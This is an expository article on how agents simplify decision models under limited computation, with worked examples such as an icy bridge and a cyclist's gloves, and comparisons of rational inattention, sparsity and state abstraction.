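# Resource-Rational Simplification of Decision Models and When It Misleads

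## Decision models and what happens when a variable is left out

A decision model describes a choice by listing the acts open to an agent, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state and the value of each outcome. No agent has the time, memory or computing power to put everything it knows into such a model, so every agent that plans has to leave things out. An agent that simplifies in a resource-rational way tries to keep only the details that improve its choices enough to justify the effort of thinking about them. Some economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how an agent should simplify, and others study how people actually do it.

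The *full model* is the most detailed decision model considered, and a *coarse model* merges states or omits variables that the full model distinguishes. An agent that acts on a coarse model may choose worse than it would with the full model, and the *decision loss* is the expected value it gives up in the real situation as a result. The *representation cost* of a variable is the burden on the agent of holding the variable and computing with it, measured in the same units as value. A *resource-rational* agent makes the best use of limited computation, taking this cost into account. Roughly, leaving a variable out is worthwhile when it saves more in representation cost than it adds in decision loss. Formal scores make this comparison precise.

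### The parts of a decision model

The statistician Leonard Savage gave decision models their standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and illustrated it with an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth, which may be rotten. There are two states, "good" and "rotten", and three acts: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the omelet but leaves a saucer to wash. As Drechsler explains in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012), an act in this framework is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state.

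To compare acts, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the state that produces it, and adds up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s

Here u(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s, which measures how much the agent values the outcome. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest sum.

Many tasks involve a sequence of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another under each action. The probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that can see the state doesn't need the earlier history. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. Its value is the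 total reward the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Researchers also draw decision models as graphs. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) sort the variables into states, decisions and utilities, and connect them with arrows that show what depends on what. Their opening example is a consumer who lives for two periods, spends part of a bank balance and income in the first, saves the rest at interest, and spends again in the second. Of the three apparent decisions (spending now, saving, and spending later), only one is a free choice, because today's spending fixes the savings and the best plan in the last period is to spend everything. Some of the apparent detail in a model can therefore be removed without loss.

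### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage meant the theory for what he called small worlds. Drechsler recounts the two proverbs Savage used to distinguish them from larger ones. In a small world an agent can look before it leaps, laying out every relevant state in advance and working out the best act. In a larger world the uncertainty is too severe for such planning, so the agent must cross the bridge when it comes to it. Savage dealt with a large problem by carving a small world out of it and solving that. A small-world choice is good to the extent that it agrees with the choice the agent would make in the *grand world*, an endlessly refined model that omits nothing relevant.

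The statistician Glenn Shafer refined the omelet problem to show what this involves. In his version, the cook's guest can tell eggs less than 36 hours old from staler ones. The two states become four, and the consequence "six-egg omelet" turns out to be a gamble between a superior omelet and an ordinary one. In Savage's theory, the utility of a small-world consequence should equal the expected utility of the gamble it stands for, and the probability of a small-world state should equal the sum of the probabilities of the finer states it contains. If a good fresh egg and a good stale egg each have probability 1/6, "good" should have probability 1/3. Savage called a small world that meets both conditions a real microcosm, and any other a pseudo-microcosm.

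The utility condition always holds for an agent whose preferences obey Savage's axioms. The probability condition can fail, because an agent's probabilities can also be inferred from its choices among small-world acts, and these may differ from the probabilities found the first way. No one could check whether they agree, because that would require the grand world itself. Shafer called that world "an outrageous fiction", and Drechsler also finds it hard to make sense of, since every model leaves something out. A workable theory of simplification has to compare a coarse model with some definite, finite full model. Even a decision loss of zero then does not guarantee a good decision, because both models may omit the same crucial fact.

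Giving up probabilities would not remove the difficulty. Conviction Narrative Theory is a rival to probabilistic accounts of choice. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) objects that its proponents fault the probabilistic approach for failing on grand-world problems, but then praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones.

### Ways to make a model coarser

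In Drechsler's example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The detailed model has four states: rain with wind, rain without wind, sun with wind, and sun without wind. *Merging states* means treating some of them as one, such as the two rainy states. *Omitting a variable* means merging all states that differ only in that variable. Omitting wind therefore leaves two states, rain and sun.

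An agent can also *cut links*. The walker then keeps both rain and wind in the model but ignores that storms tend to bring them together. This makes a two-variable model only slightly simpler, but the reduction grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables have just over a million combinations, each with its own probability, whereas an agent that treats the variables as independent needs only twenty numbers.

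In tasks with several steps, the agent can *shorten history* by keeping only a summary of the past. The two-period consumer can forget what it spent in the first period because its bank balance captures everything about that period that matters for the second. Benthall and Lujan also treat a version with habit formation, where past spending affects present enjoyment, so the balance alone is not enough. Their framework can include memory formation and its costs in the decision problem, whereas standard models with partly hidden states assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally from what it has observed.

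Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, separates two defects that any of these moves can produce. The states can be too coarse, or the list of states may not be exhaustive. Suppose a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's states are too coarse if they include a tsunami as one possibility without distinguishing which side it would come from. The list is not exhaustive if the planner doesn't think of a tsunami at all. An agent may leave out a possibility to save mental effort, by oversight, or because the agent can't conceive of it. Weighing the effort of considering a possibility against the benefit can guide only an agent that could have considered it.

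Savage thought a small world should normally blur distinctions between states rather than drop states, except those the agent considers "virtually impossible". But how improbable a state must be before an agent can safely drop it depends on the payoffs and on what the agent puts in its place.

### Averaging out and deleting: the icy bridge

*Averaging out* a variable means omitting it but keeping its average effect on probabilities and payoffs, while *deleting* it means omitting it as if it had no effect. Both methods leave the agent with the same short list of states, but an invented example shows how much their results can differ.

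A driver can take a bridge or a road, and can see whether the bridge is icy before choosing. The bridge is worth 10 when dry and −100 when icy, while the road is always worth 6. A driver with the full model takes the bridge when it is dry and the road when the bridge is icy. If the bridge is icy 2% of the time, the average value per trip is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92.

A driver who averages out the ice gives the bridge a single payoff, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. This is more than 6, so the driver crosses every day and earns 7.8 on average. A driver who deletes the ice values the bridge at 10 and also crosses every day, expecting 10 but earning the same 7.8. The decision loss is 2.12 for both drivers.

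If the chance of ice rises to 5%, a driver using the full model earns 9.8 on average. The average payoff of the bridge falls to 4.5, so the averaging driver switches to the road and earns 6. The deleting driver still compares 10 with 6, keeps crossing the bridge, and earns 4.5 on average.

| Chance of ice | Full model | Averaging out | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.92 | 7.8 (bridge) | 7.8 (bridge) |
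| 5% | 9.8 | 6 (road) | 4.5 (bridge) |

If the chance of ice is p, the driver earns 10 − 4p on average with the full model and 10 − 110p by crossing every day, so deleting the ice variable loses 106p. Averaging it out loses the same amount until p reaches 4/110, or about 3.6%, when the driver stops using the bridge. Above that point the loss is 4 − 4p, so it never exceeds about 3.85. At a 20% chance of ice, deleting loses 21.2 and averaging out loses 3.2.

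Averaging out preserves the ranking of acts that ignore the variable. "Always the bridge" and "always the road" keep their true expected values, so the driver picks the better of them. But the coarse model cannot represent the act that responds to the variable, "the bridge unless it is icy", because it has no icy state to attach the condition to. Dietrich gives a formal counterpart, in which an act that makes someone rich if a coin lands heads has no representation in a model whose states do not include the coin toss. If the driver could not see the ice in advance, the conditional act would be impossible to carry out anyway, and averaging out would do no harm.

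Deleting loses the conditional act too, and can reverse the ranking of the remaining acts. Dropping the icy state raises the probability of a dry bridge from 95% to 100%. In general, the remaining probabilities increase proportionally until they sum to 1, which is also how Dietrich's rational agent adjusts them when its awareness changes. This doesn't change the ranking if all the acts have the same payoff in the dropped state, but here that state contains the one payoff that should have determined the choice.

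Leaving out the ice can still be the right choice. If looking for ice and thinking about it reduce the value of each trip by 3, then the coarse model is better at a 2% chance of ice, since it loses only 2.12. Deleting the variable also doesn't require the driver to know how often ice forms, whereas averaging it out requires that figure or at least a record of how past crossings turned out.

### Why averages work for expected utility, and fail for some rivals

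The ranking survives averaging because expected utility is a sum, and the total does not depend on how one brackets the terms. Divide the states into groups, and give act a in group B the utility

U(a, B) = Σ P(s | B) · u(a, s), summed over the states s in B

Multiplying each of these by P(B) and adding the results gives exactly the original expected utility. Decision theorists call this *partition invariance*, where a partition is a division of the states into groups. The philosopher James Joyce formulated expected utility theory so that it has this property.

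The guarantee holds only if the weights are the probabilities of the detailed states given the group, and given the act as well if the act can influence which state comes about. In the omelet problem, the cook can end up with a five-egg omelet either by throwing away a good egg or by finding a rotten one in the saucer. If one rotten egg suggests that the whole batch is old, the omelet is worth less in the second case. A cook who gives "five-egg omelet" the same value in both cases has averaged incorrectly, and the coarse ranking may be wrong.

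Some theories of rational choice lack partition invariance even with perfect weights. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of an act. In Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome in turn, the agent adds the increase in utility over the previous outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, and r(p) = p² makes the agent cautious.

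A gamble pays 0 or 8 with probability 1/4 each, and 16 with probability 1/2. Its expected utility is 10, but the cautious agent values it at (3/4)² × 8 + (1/2)² × 8 = 6.5. The two lower outcomes by themselves form an even gamble between 0 and 8, which this agent values at (1/2)² × 8 = 2. Merging them into a single outcome of 2 gives a coarse gamble that pays 2 or 16 with equal probability, which the agent values at 2 + (1/2)² × 14 = 5.5. If offered a certain 6 instead, the agent would keep the gamble when using the detailed model but give it up when using the coarse one. Replacing the lower outcomes with their ordinary average, 4, also gives the wrong value, because it raises the value of the gamble to 7.

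The philosopher Rachael Briggs used this to object that agents of Buchak's kind lose a valuable tool for making decisions manageable. Buchak replies that they lose only part of it. In Briggs's example, a shopper is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the shopper can group the outcomes into a cursed block and an uncursed block and give each a stable value. Grouping by topping fails because each block then mixes very good outcomes with very bad ones, and its value depends on what happens outside it. A block can be given a stable value only if no outcome outside it falls between its best and worst outcomes. The numerical gamble meets this requirement, and a replacement value of 3⅓ keeps the total at 6.5. The agent can find that value only by taking account of how probable the rest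 of the gamble is.

Buchak suggests that such an agent is appropriately selective about how it frames a problem. The restriction is still a burden for an agent short of computing power, because it has to know how the detailed outcomes rank before it can merge them safely, and it wanted to merge them largely to avoid needing that knowledge. The ranking can also differ between acts, so a grouping that works for one act may distort the evaluation of another.

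### Rationality for agents with limited computation

The economist Herbert Simon objected that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed the study of *bounded rationality*. In his best-known model, *satisficing*, the agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. This model describes many people and firms well, but it is less useful for determining which features of an option the agent should examine.

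*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard for designers of agents. Outside trivial environments, no agent can be perfectly rational, maximizing expected utility at every instant, because computation takes time. A program that only reaches the right answer eventually is of little use, since in chess it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best line of deliberation for each decision also takes computation, and is often harder than the decision itself.

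Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs. Given a machine M and a set of environments E with their probabilities, every program l that can run on M has an expected value V(l, M, E), which accounts for any delay the program causes. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program has the highest value of all the programs the machine can run. Some program always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. One of their examples has three decision procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of two, five and seven seconds. Under a known deadline of six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that time penalty. Similarly, a coarse model can be worth using if its guidance is somewhat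 worse but available sooner.

Lieder (2020) brought bounded optimality into psychology as resource rationality, and redefined human rationality as the use of strategies that make the best of the mind's limited resources. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) developed this idea into a method for explaining how people think. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so the method narrows the candidates by combining assumptions about the mind's limits with the assumption that people use their limited resources well.

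Simon's satisficer stops at an option that is good enough, whether or not a better stopping rule exists. Russell and Subramanian look for the best program for a machine that the designer can specify. Lieder and Griffiths study the human mind, which they cannot specify in the same way, so they have to make assumptions about the resources its computations use before they can say what its best strategy would be. A researcher free to adjust those assumptions after seeing the data could make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the method is convincing only where independent evidence constrains them.

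For the driver at the bridge, the practical difference is when the simplifying happens. Someone who decides each morning whether ice is worth thinking about is already thinking about ice. Under bounded optimality, we instead compare standing habits, such as never checking, always checking, or checking only when the temperature drops below freezing, by how well each works over a whole year of trips.

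## How to score a smaller model

An agent can score a candidate model M by taking the value of acting on it in the real situation and subtracting what the model costs to hold and use:

score(M) = V(M) − C(M)

V(M) is the expected value of whatever the agent would choose using M, computed with the probabilities and payoffs of the full model. C(M) is the representation cost. The model with the highest score also has the lowest sum of decision loss and representation cost.

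When the bridge has a 2% chance of ice, leaving ice out of the model loses the driver 2.12 per trip, so the driver should include it only if checking for ice and thinking about it loses less than that. At a 5% chance, the limit is 3.8 for a driver who would otherwise average the ice out and 5.3 for one who would otherwise delete it.

V must be computed with the full model. At a 2% chance of ice, a driver whose model leaves out the ice expects 10 from every crossing, more than the 9.92 a driver who checks can expect. If each model were used to compute its own value, leaving out the ice would always look like an improvement. An agent that could easily compute V with the full model would have little need for a coarse one, so an agent that does need a coarse model also needs a way to find good candidates with less computation. The score is still a useful standard for judging the model the agent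 chooses, and psychologists have used a version of it, the value of representation, to predict which obstacles people notice in a maze.

### The causal frame problem

Any piece of knowledge could bear on any question. The frame problem is the difficulty of picking out the relevant pieces without going through all of them. In *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, Icard and Goodman (2015) consider an agent whose knowledge forms a large network of causes and effects, and ask which part of the network the agent should use for a given task.

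They begin with a probability distribution P over all the variables. A query divides these into the variables the agent wants to know about, the ones it has observed, and the rest. A submodel P* keeps the variables the agent is asking about but can drop any of the others. Their first measure of what this costs is the expected-utility gap:

Δ = (expected utility of acting on P) − (expected utility of acting on P*)

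Both terms treat P as the truth and use the same rule for turning probabilities into acts. Δ is therefore the decision loss, before any saving in representation cost. Their second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves:

KL(P‖P*) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / P*(x)], summed over the possible answers x

Each probability is conditional on the evidence that its model includes. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and becomes very large when P* gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under P. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The resource-rational submodel minimizes the sum of the KL divergence and a measure of the resources the submodel uses.

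Some variables can be removed without making the model less accurate. If the driver can see whether the bridge is icy, last night's temperature doesn't help them judge whether it is safe to cross. Icard and Goodman point out that removing such a variable leaves the KL divergence unchanged and reduces the computation needed.

The two measures coincide for one kind of decision, in which the agent has to state a probability for each answer and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. For other decisions they can differ greatly.

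### How much of the past to keep

The first example in the paper is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states in which each state depends only on the one before and produces a noisy observation. The states might be high or low air pressure, and the observations sun or clouds. The pressure stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and the sky indicates it correctly with probability 0.8. Every past day has some influence on tomorrow, so the full model is infinite. A submodel keeps the last few days and treats high and low pressure as equally likely before that. The even split is also the long-run average here, so the submodel averages out the distant past.

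Suppose it has been sunny for as long as anyone remembers. A forecaster who considers only today's sky puts the probability of high pressure tomorrow at 0.74. Including yesterday raises this to 0.835, and adding the day before raises it to 0.862. Using an endless record of sunny days would raise it only to 0.872.

Icard and Goodman add a penalty of 0.02 for each hidden state in the model, so a state is worth including if it reduces the KL divergence by more than 0.02 bits. The best number of states depends on how persistent the weather is. They measure persistence by the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. In this example it is 0.8, the chance that the weather stays the same minus the chance that it changes. One state is enough for eigenvalues from 0.1 to 0.3, two for 0.4 to 0.7, and three for 0.8 and 0.9. If the penalty is more than 0.148 per state, one state is enough for all eigenvalues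 from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose 0.02 arbitrarily, but with any penalty above zero the best model has a finite number of states.

### A wrong model that makes better guesses

In the second example, someone sees Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonders whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be wearing them because she is going cycling, in which case she probably has the bicycle, or because she has lost her usual gloves. The submodel leaves out the lost gloves.

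Icard and Goodman try many settings for this network. In the first, Mary has a 50% chance of going cycling and a 50% chance of having lost her gloves. She always wears cycling gloves if either is true, and always brings the bicycle if she is going cycling. Each effect also has a 5% chance of occurring without any of these causes. If she is wearing cycling gloves, the correct probability that she has the bicycle is 0.673, but the submodel gives 0.955. The KL divergence is 0.594 bits, the highest of the examples they list.

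They then suppose that the observer has to guess whether Mary has the bicycle, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The observer doesn't calculate the probability, but imagines one outcome at random from the model and guesses that. Psychologists have proposed that people make some decisions from very few mental samples of this kind. With the correct model, the observer guesses "bicycle" 67.3% of the time and is right with probability

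0.673 × 0.673 + 0.327 × 0.327 ≈ 0.560

With the submodel, the observer guesses "bicycle" 95.5% of the time and is right with probability

0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 ≈ 0.657

An observer who works out the probabilities and picks the likelier answer will say "bicycle" with either model.

| How the observer guesses | Correct model | Submodel |
|---|---|---|
| From one random sample | 0.560 | 0.657 |
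| By picking the likelier answer | 0.673 | 0.673 |

If the true probability is p and the submodel gives q, the gap for the sampling observer is Δ = (2p − 1)(p − q). When p is above one half, any overestimate makes Δ negative, so the observer does better with the submodel. An observer who samples from the correct model sometimes chooses the less likely answer, and overestimating p makes this happen less often. Taking the majority answer from several samples of the correct model would require more than twenty samples to match a single sample from the submodel.

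A model's value therefore depends on how the agent uses it, which is also why Russell and Subramanian compared whole programs. It also depends on the stakes. Suppose the observer can either decline to guess or bet on the bicycle, winning 1 if it is there and losing 3 if it isn't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of the bicycle is above 0.75. An observer who calculates with the correct model declines, while one who calculates with the submodel accepts and loses 0.31 on average. The submodel is equally inaccurate in both tasks, but the decision loss rises from zero to 0.31.

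Across more than seven million settings of the network, Icard and Goodman find an average KL divergence of 0.060 bits and an average loss of 0.024 for the sampling observer. Including the lost gloves would be worthwhile for this observer only if it took very little extra effort. They tentatively conclude that ignoring an alternative cause can be reasonable even though it makes judgments less accurate.

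The smaller model leaves out the lost gloves, so it calculates as if Mary could not have lost them. Averaging over whether she had lost them would have removed the error. If Mary is not cycling, the chance that she wears cycling gloves for some other reason is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. With this figure as the background chance instead of 0.05, the smaller model gives exactly 0.673. It then fails only if the observer later learns whether Mary has lost her gloves, because it has no variable for that information.

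### Why people overlook other causes

People often ignore alternative causes, and they do so more often when predicting an effect than when inferring a cause. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) found this among mental health practitioners as well as students. One group of practitioners rated how likely a patient with depression was to show lethargy, first in general and then assuming nothing else could be causing it. Ruling out other causes should lower the rating, but it only fell from 6.9 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale. Another group rated how likely depression was, given lethargy. Ruling out other causes raised their rating from 5.9 to 6.7, as it should.

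Icard and Goodman suggest that people neglect alternative causes where doing so reduces accuracy less. Suppose that flu causes fever 80% of the time. Someone who ignores all other causes will predict fever in a flu patient with probability 0.8, and the correct figure must lie between 0.8 and 1. But if the same person sees a fever, they will conclude that the patient certainly has flu, which can be badly wrong if they have neglected even one other cause.

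The KL divergences fit this explanation. Averaged over all settings, neglecting the alternative gives a divergence of 0.357 bits in prediction. In diagnosis, the divergence is infinite if the submodel allows no other way for the effect to occur, 1.740 bits if it allows a 1% background chance, and 0.916 bits if it allows 5%.

The expected-utility results support the explanation much less. Icard and Goodman report average losses of 0.378 in diagnosis and 0.174 in prediction for agents that pick the likelier answer, but the figures appear to use different payoff scales. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0 in both tasks, the average losses are nearly equal, at about 0.18 and 0.17. Agents that act on one random sample lose more on average from neglect in prediction than in diagnosis, whereas the explanation requires them to lose less.

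Results vary widely by setting. When the cause is rare and weak and the alternative is strong, the sampling agent loses 0.54 in prediction and 0.67 in diagnosis, with payoffs of 0 and 1. (The published table shows twice these amounts, which fits payoffs of +1 and −1.) When the alternative is weak too, neglect slightly helps in prediction but lowers the payoff by about 0.28 in diagnosis. So the explanation works if people are trying to state accurate probabilities, as the experiments asked them to, but less well if they learned the habit from making simple choices.

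Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, had already found neglect where it does serious damage. They taught 96 students about invented categories, such as a type of star whose high density tends to give it many planets. Some students learned that the named cause produced its effect 40% of the time, and others learned 80%. All learned that other causes produced one effect in 25% of cases and another in 75%, and all could see a diagram of the causes while they answered.

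For the 40% cause, the correct probability of the effect is 0.55 with the weak alternatives and 0.85 with the strong ones, but the students' predictions did not differ between the two. They had understood the information about the alternatives, because they used it correctly when the named cause was absent. For the 80% cause, the correct answers differ by only ten points. If people neglected alternatives only where the error would be small, students given the 40% cause should have paid more attention to the alternatives than students given the 80% cause, but both groups ignored them equally. In a later experiment, students took an alternative's strength into account when told that it was present, but not when told that its presence was unknown.

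The same habit can affect how people bet money. Fernbach and Rehder describe an earlier experiment in which participants could bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives in the 2010 US midterm elections. Those who had first read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate were less willing to bet on a Republican win than those who had read nothing. Thinking about one weak cause had apparently led them to neglect stronger ones.

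Icard and Goodman acknowledge the serious errors, and suggest that people may choose how much detail to include for broad types of problem, such as prediction in general, rather than for each problem separately. Fernbach and Rehder similarly think that people may have learned from experience which shortcuts are usually safe. But unless researchers specify the types of problem in advance, they can explain almost any individual error by placing it in a type where neglect is usually worthwhile. The asymmetry may also have more than one source. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) review evidence that people are more confident reasoning from causes to effects than from effects to causes. They attribute only some cases of this to how people treat alternative causes.

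### A price on information or a price on variables

Economists have developed two well-known versions of the score, which penalize different things. The theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced, penalizes the agent for acquiring information about the state of the world. The penalty is usually proportional to the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty, measured in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question reduces uncertainty by one bit if both answers are equally likely, and by less if the agent already considers one answer more likely. The agent can also get partial information from a noisy signal, which it designs to suit the decision.

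In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, Xavier Gabaix (2011) describes an agent who builds a simplified model of the world, as economists do, and attends only to the variables that matter most. Each variable starts at a default value, and moving it towards the truth incurs a penalty proportional to the size of the adjustment.

The shape of this charge determines whether the agent ignores anything completely. Suppose a shopkeeper's ideal price change is 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃, where the x's are independent market indicators, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Missing the ideal price by d costs ½d². The shopkeeper can save effort by responding less strongly to each indicator.

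| Charge for responding with strength b | Best responses to the three indicators |
|---|---|
| b, in proportion to the response | 4, 1, 0 |
| ½b², rising with its square | 2.5, 1, 0.25 |
| 1 for any response at all | 5, 2, 0 |

The squared charge is almost zero for a very small response, so the shopkeeper never ignores an indicator entirely. The flat charge does set some responses to zero, but it makes larger problems hard to solve. When indicators are correlated, the benefit of using one depends on which others the shopkeeper uses, and twenty indicators have about a million combinations to compare. Gabaix prefers the proportional charge because it sets some responses to zero and keeps the mathematics manageable, although it makes the shopkeeper underreact even to the most important indicator.

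The *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"* (Gabaix, 2014) says that the default typically sets each variable to its expected value. This is close to averaging out, but the two can differ when payoffs don't change in proportion to the variable. If ice 5 mm thick covers the bridge on 2% of days, the average thickness is 0.1 mm. A driver who puts this figure into the model, and thinks that such a thin film is harmless, will value the bridge at 10. This is the same result as deleting ice from the model, because the driver's valuation leaves out the ice's average effect.

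### When the choice of cost changes the answer

The icy bridge example shows how much depends on the type of penalty. Suppose one driver incurs a penalty of 3 per trip for keeping ice in the model, however common ice is, and another incurs a penalty of 10 per bit of information about whether the bridge is icy. Each driver either checks fully or averages over the icy and ice-free cases.

| Chance of ice | Decision loss without ice | Paying 3 for the variable | Paying 10 per bit |
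|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.12 | leave out | keep (cost 1.41) |
| 5% | 3.8 | keep | keep (cost 2.86) |
| 20% | 3.2 | keep | leave out (cost 7.22) |

Checking a bridge for rare ice takes few bits because the answer is nearly always "no", but the driver still has to check every day. If the main burden is remembering to check, a penalty per bit understates the effort of tracking a rare danger, and using it will favor keeping variables that a real agent doesn't have the capacity to track. A penalty per variable has the opposite weakness, since it is the same for a question that is almost settled as for one that is wide open.

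If the second driver can get partial information, ice stays in the model at 20%. With the best noisy signal, the driver crosses on about 22% of dry days and almost never on icy ones, and scores 6.07, compared with 6 for always taking the road. Rational inattention tends to keep a variable but track it less precisely, whereas a penalty per variable would remove it.

A penalty per bit can be useful when the task is to predict as much as possible. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) finds that a three-state model of a random process loses little predictability, even though the best possible prediction needs six states. But the information that is easiest to predict may be useless for the decision. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) addresses this by making the best trade-off between compression and informativeness depend on what the information is worth to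 the agent in its situation. *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2023) reports three studies with 1,391 participants, in which people preferred more compressed causal models when all else was equal and accepted some loss of information to get them.

Removing a variable can increase the number of computation steps. Suppose one disease causes twenty symptoms, each present or absent, and the symptoms are otherwise unrelated. A model that includes the disease needs 41 numbers: the probability of the disease, and two probabilities for each symptom. An agent that averages out the disease has one variable fewer, but all the symptoms now depend on one another, and a full table of their joint probabilities has more than a million entries. If the agent ignored this dependence, it would be deleting the disease rather than averaging it out. Icard and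 Goodman allow for such cases by suggesting that the penalty for computation could depend on the network's structure, such as its tree width, which largely determines how hard exact calculation is.

Even a single bit can take a great deal of computation to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows how a signal is produced but has to work out what it implies. For example, if a road agency published the program behind its ice warnings, a driver could read every line and still find it hard to calculate how likely a warning is on a dry day.

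Liu proves that, unless one act is best in every state, no efficient method can always choose the best act for every signal-producing process. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, and the result holds even with only two possible signals. Under a similar assumption, an agent that wants a guarantee covering every signal cannot efficiently do even slightly better than it could by ignoring the signal. In the icy bridge example, no act is best in every state, because the bridge is best when dry and the road is best when the bridge is icy.

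This result concerns the worst case, and looking at a real bridge is easy. Liu also shows that when the number of possible signals is limited, an agent can get close to the best choice with high probability by simulating the process many times. Still, a penalty per bit would be the same for the warning program and a glance at the road if they were equally informative.

The effort a model requires can also be one-time or recurring. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition (2023)* distinguishes the computation needed to run an algorithm from the complexity of the algorithm itself, and notes that most resource-rational models include only the first. A driver learns a rule about ice once, but has to check the bridge on every trip. Suppose learning the rule takes 50 units of effort and each check takes 1, with benefits measured in the same units. At a 2% chance of ice, the rule gives a net benefit of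 1.12 per trip, so it takes 45 trips to make up for the effort of learning it. Ice is therefore worth including in the model for someone who lives nearby, but not for a visitor who will cross the bridge ten times.

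## How much merging states can cost, and when it helps

An agent can leave some details out of its model without any decision loss. The simplest case is a variable that tells the agent nothing more about the outcome once it takes account of what it already knows. The known facts K *screen off* such a variable Z if, for every act a,

P(outcome | K, a, Z) = P(outcome | K, a)

Last night's temperature is such a variable for a driver who can see the bridge. Which variables are irrelevant depends on the task. As *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out, someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen doesn't need to think about where their car is. When they leave for work, they will need to know. Removing one variable can also make another relevant. For example, a driver with two perfectly reliable ice sensors can ignore either one, but not both.

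In a task with several steps, an agent can ignore a variable without loss if it affects neither the rewards nor how the remaining variables change. Similarly, a *state abstraction*, which treats several states of an MDP as one, causes no loss if, for every action, the states it merges have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each merged state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. If the hallway is 100 squares long and 5 wide, the full model has 500 positions. Only the distance to the exit matters, so the agent can merge the 5 squares at each distance and plan with 100 states.

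An agent has to apply this test to a whole grouping of states at once, rather than to one pair at a time. For example, two squares in the same row lead to different squares ahead, and they count as alike only because the abstraction merges those squares too.

### Weaker tests for merging

Many groupings fail this test but are harmless. Weaker tests use the *optimal action value* Q*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A reward k steps ahead counts gᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount g is between 0 and 1.

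Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five tests for grouping states. Each test in the table is weaker than the one above it, so any grouping that passes one test also passes those below. Planning means computing the best policy for the merged model, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the states in each group. Q-learning estimates action values by trial and error.

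| What the merged states share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | yes | yes |
| Action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| Optimal action values | yes | yes |
| Best action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | not always | not always |

The third test works because averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged. To see why the fourth works, suppose the best action is worth 5 in each of two states, and another action is worth 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The merged model gives the other action a value between 1 and 4, which is wrong for both states but still below 5. The error matters only if the best action becomes unavailable. Value-equivalent models, which some AI agents learn for planning, are similarly trained to get values right without necessarily reproducing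 other details.

The fifth test can fail because the values of states guide earlier choices. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left for no immediate reward or right for a reward of 1. The left turn leads to a place where driving on earns 10, and the right turn to a place where driving on earns 2. Stopping earns nothing in either place, so driving on is the best action in both. If the driver's model merges the two places with equal weights, driving on appears to earn 6. Turning left then looks worth 6 and turning right 7, so the driver turns right and earns a total of 3 instead of the 10 from turning left.

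The coarse model of the icy bridge failed because it could not express the best policy. At the junction, the merged model can express "turn left, then drive on", but ranks it below a worse policy. Abel measures the loss from an abstraction by the best policy it can express, and by that measure merging states with the same best action causes no loss. Abel adds that an agent can learn a good policy only if the policy is expressible, but that this does not guarantee the agent will learn it.

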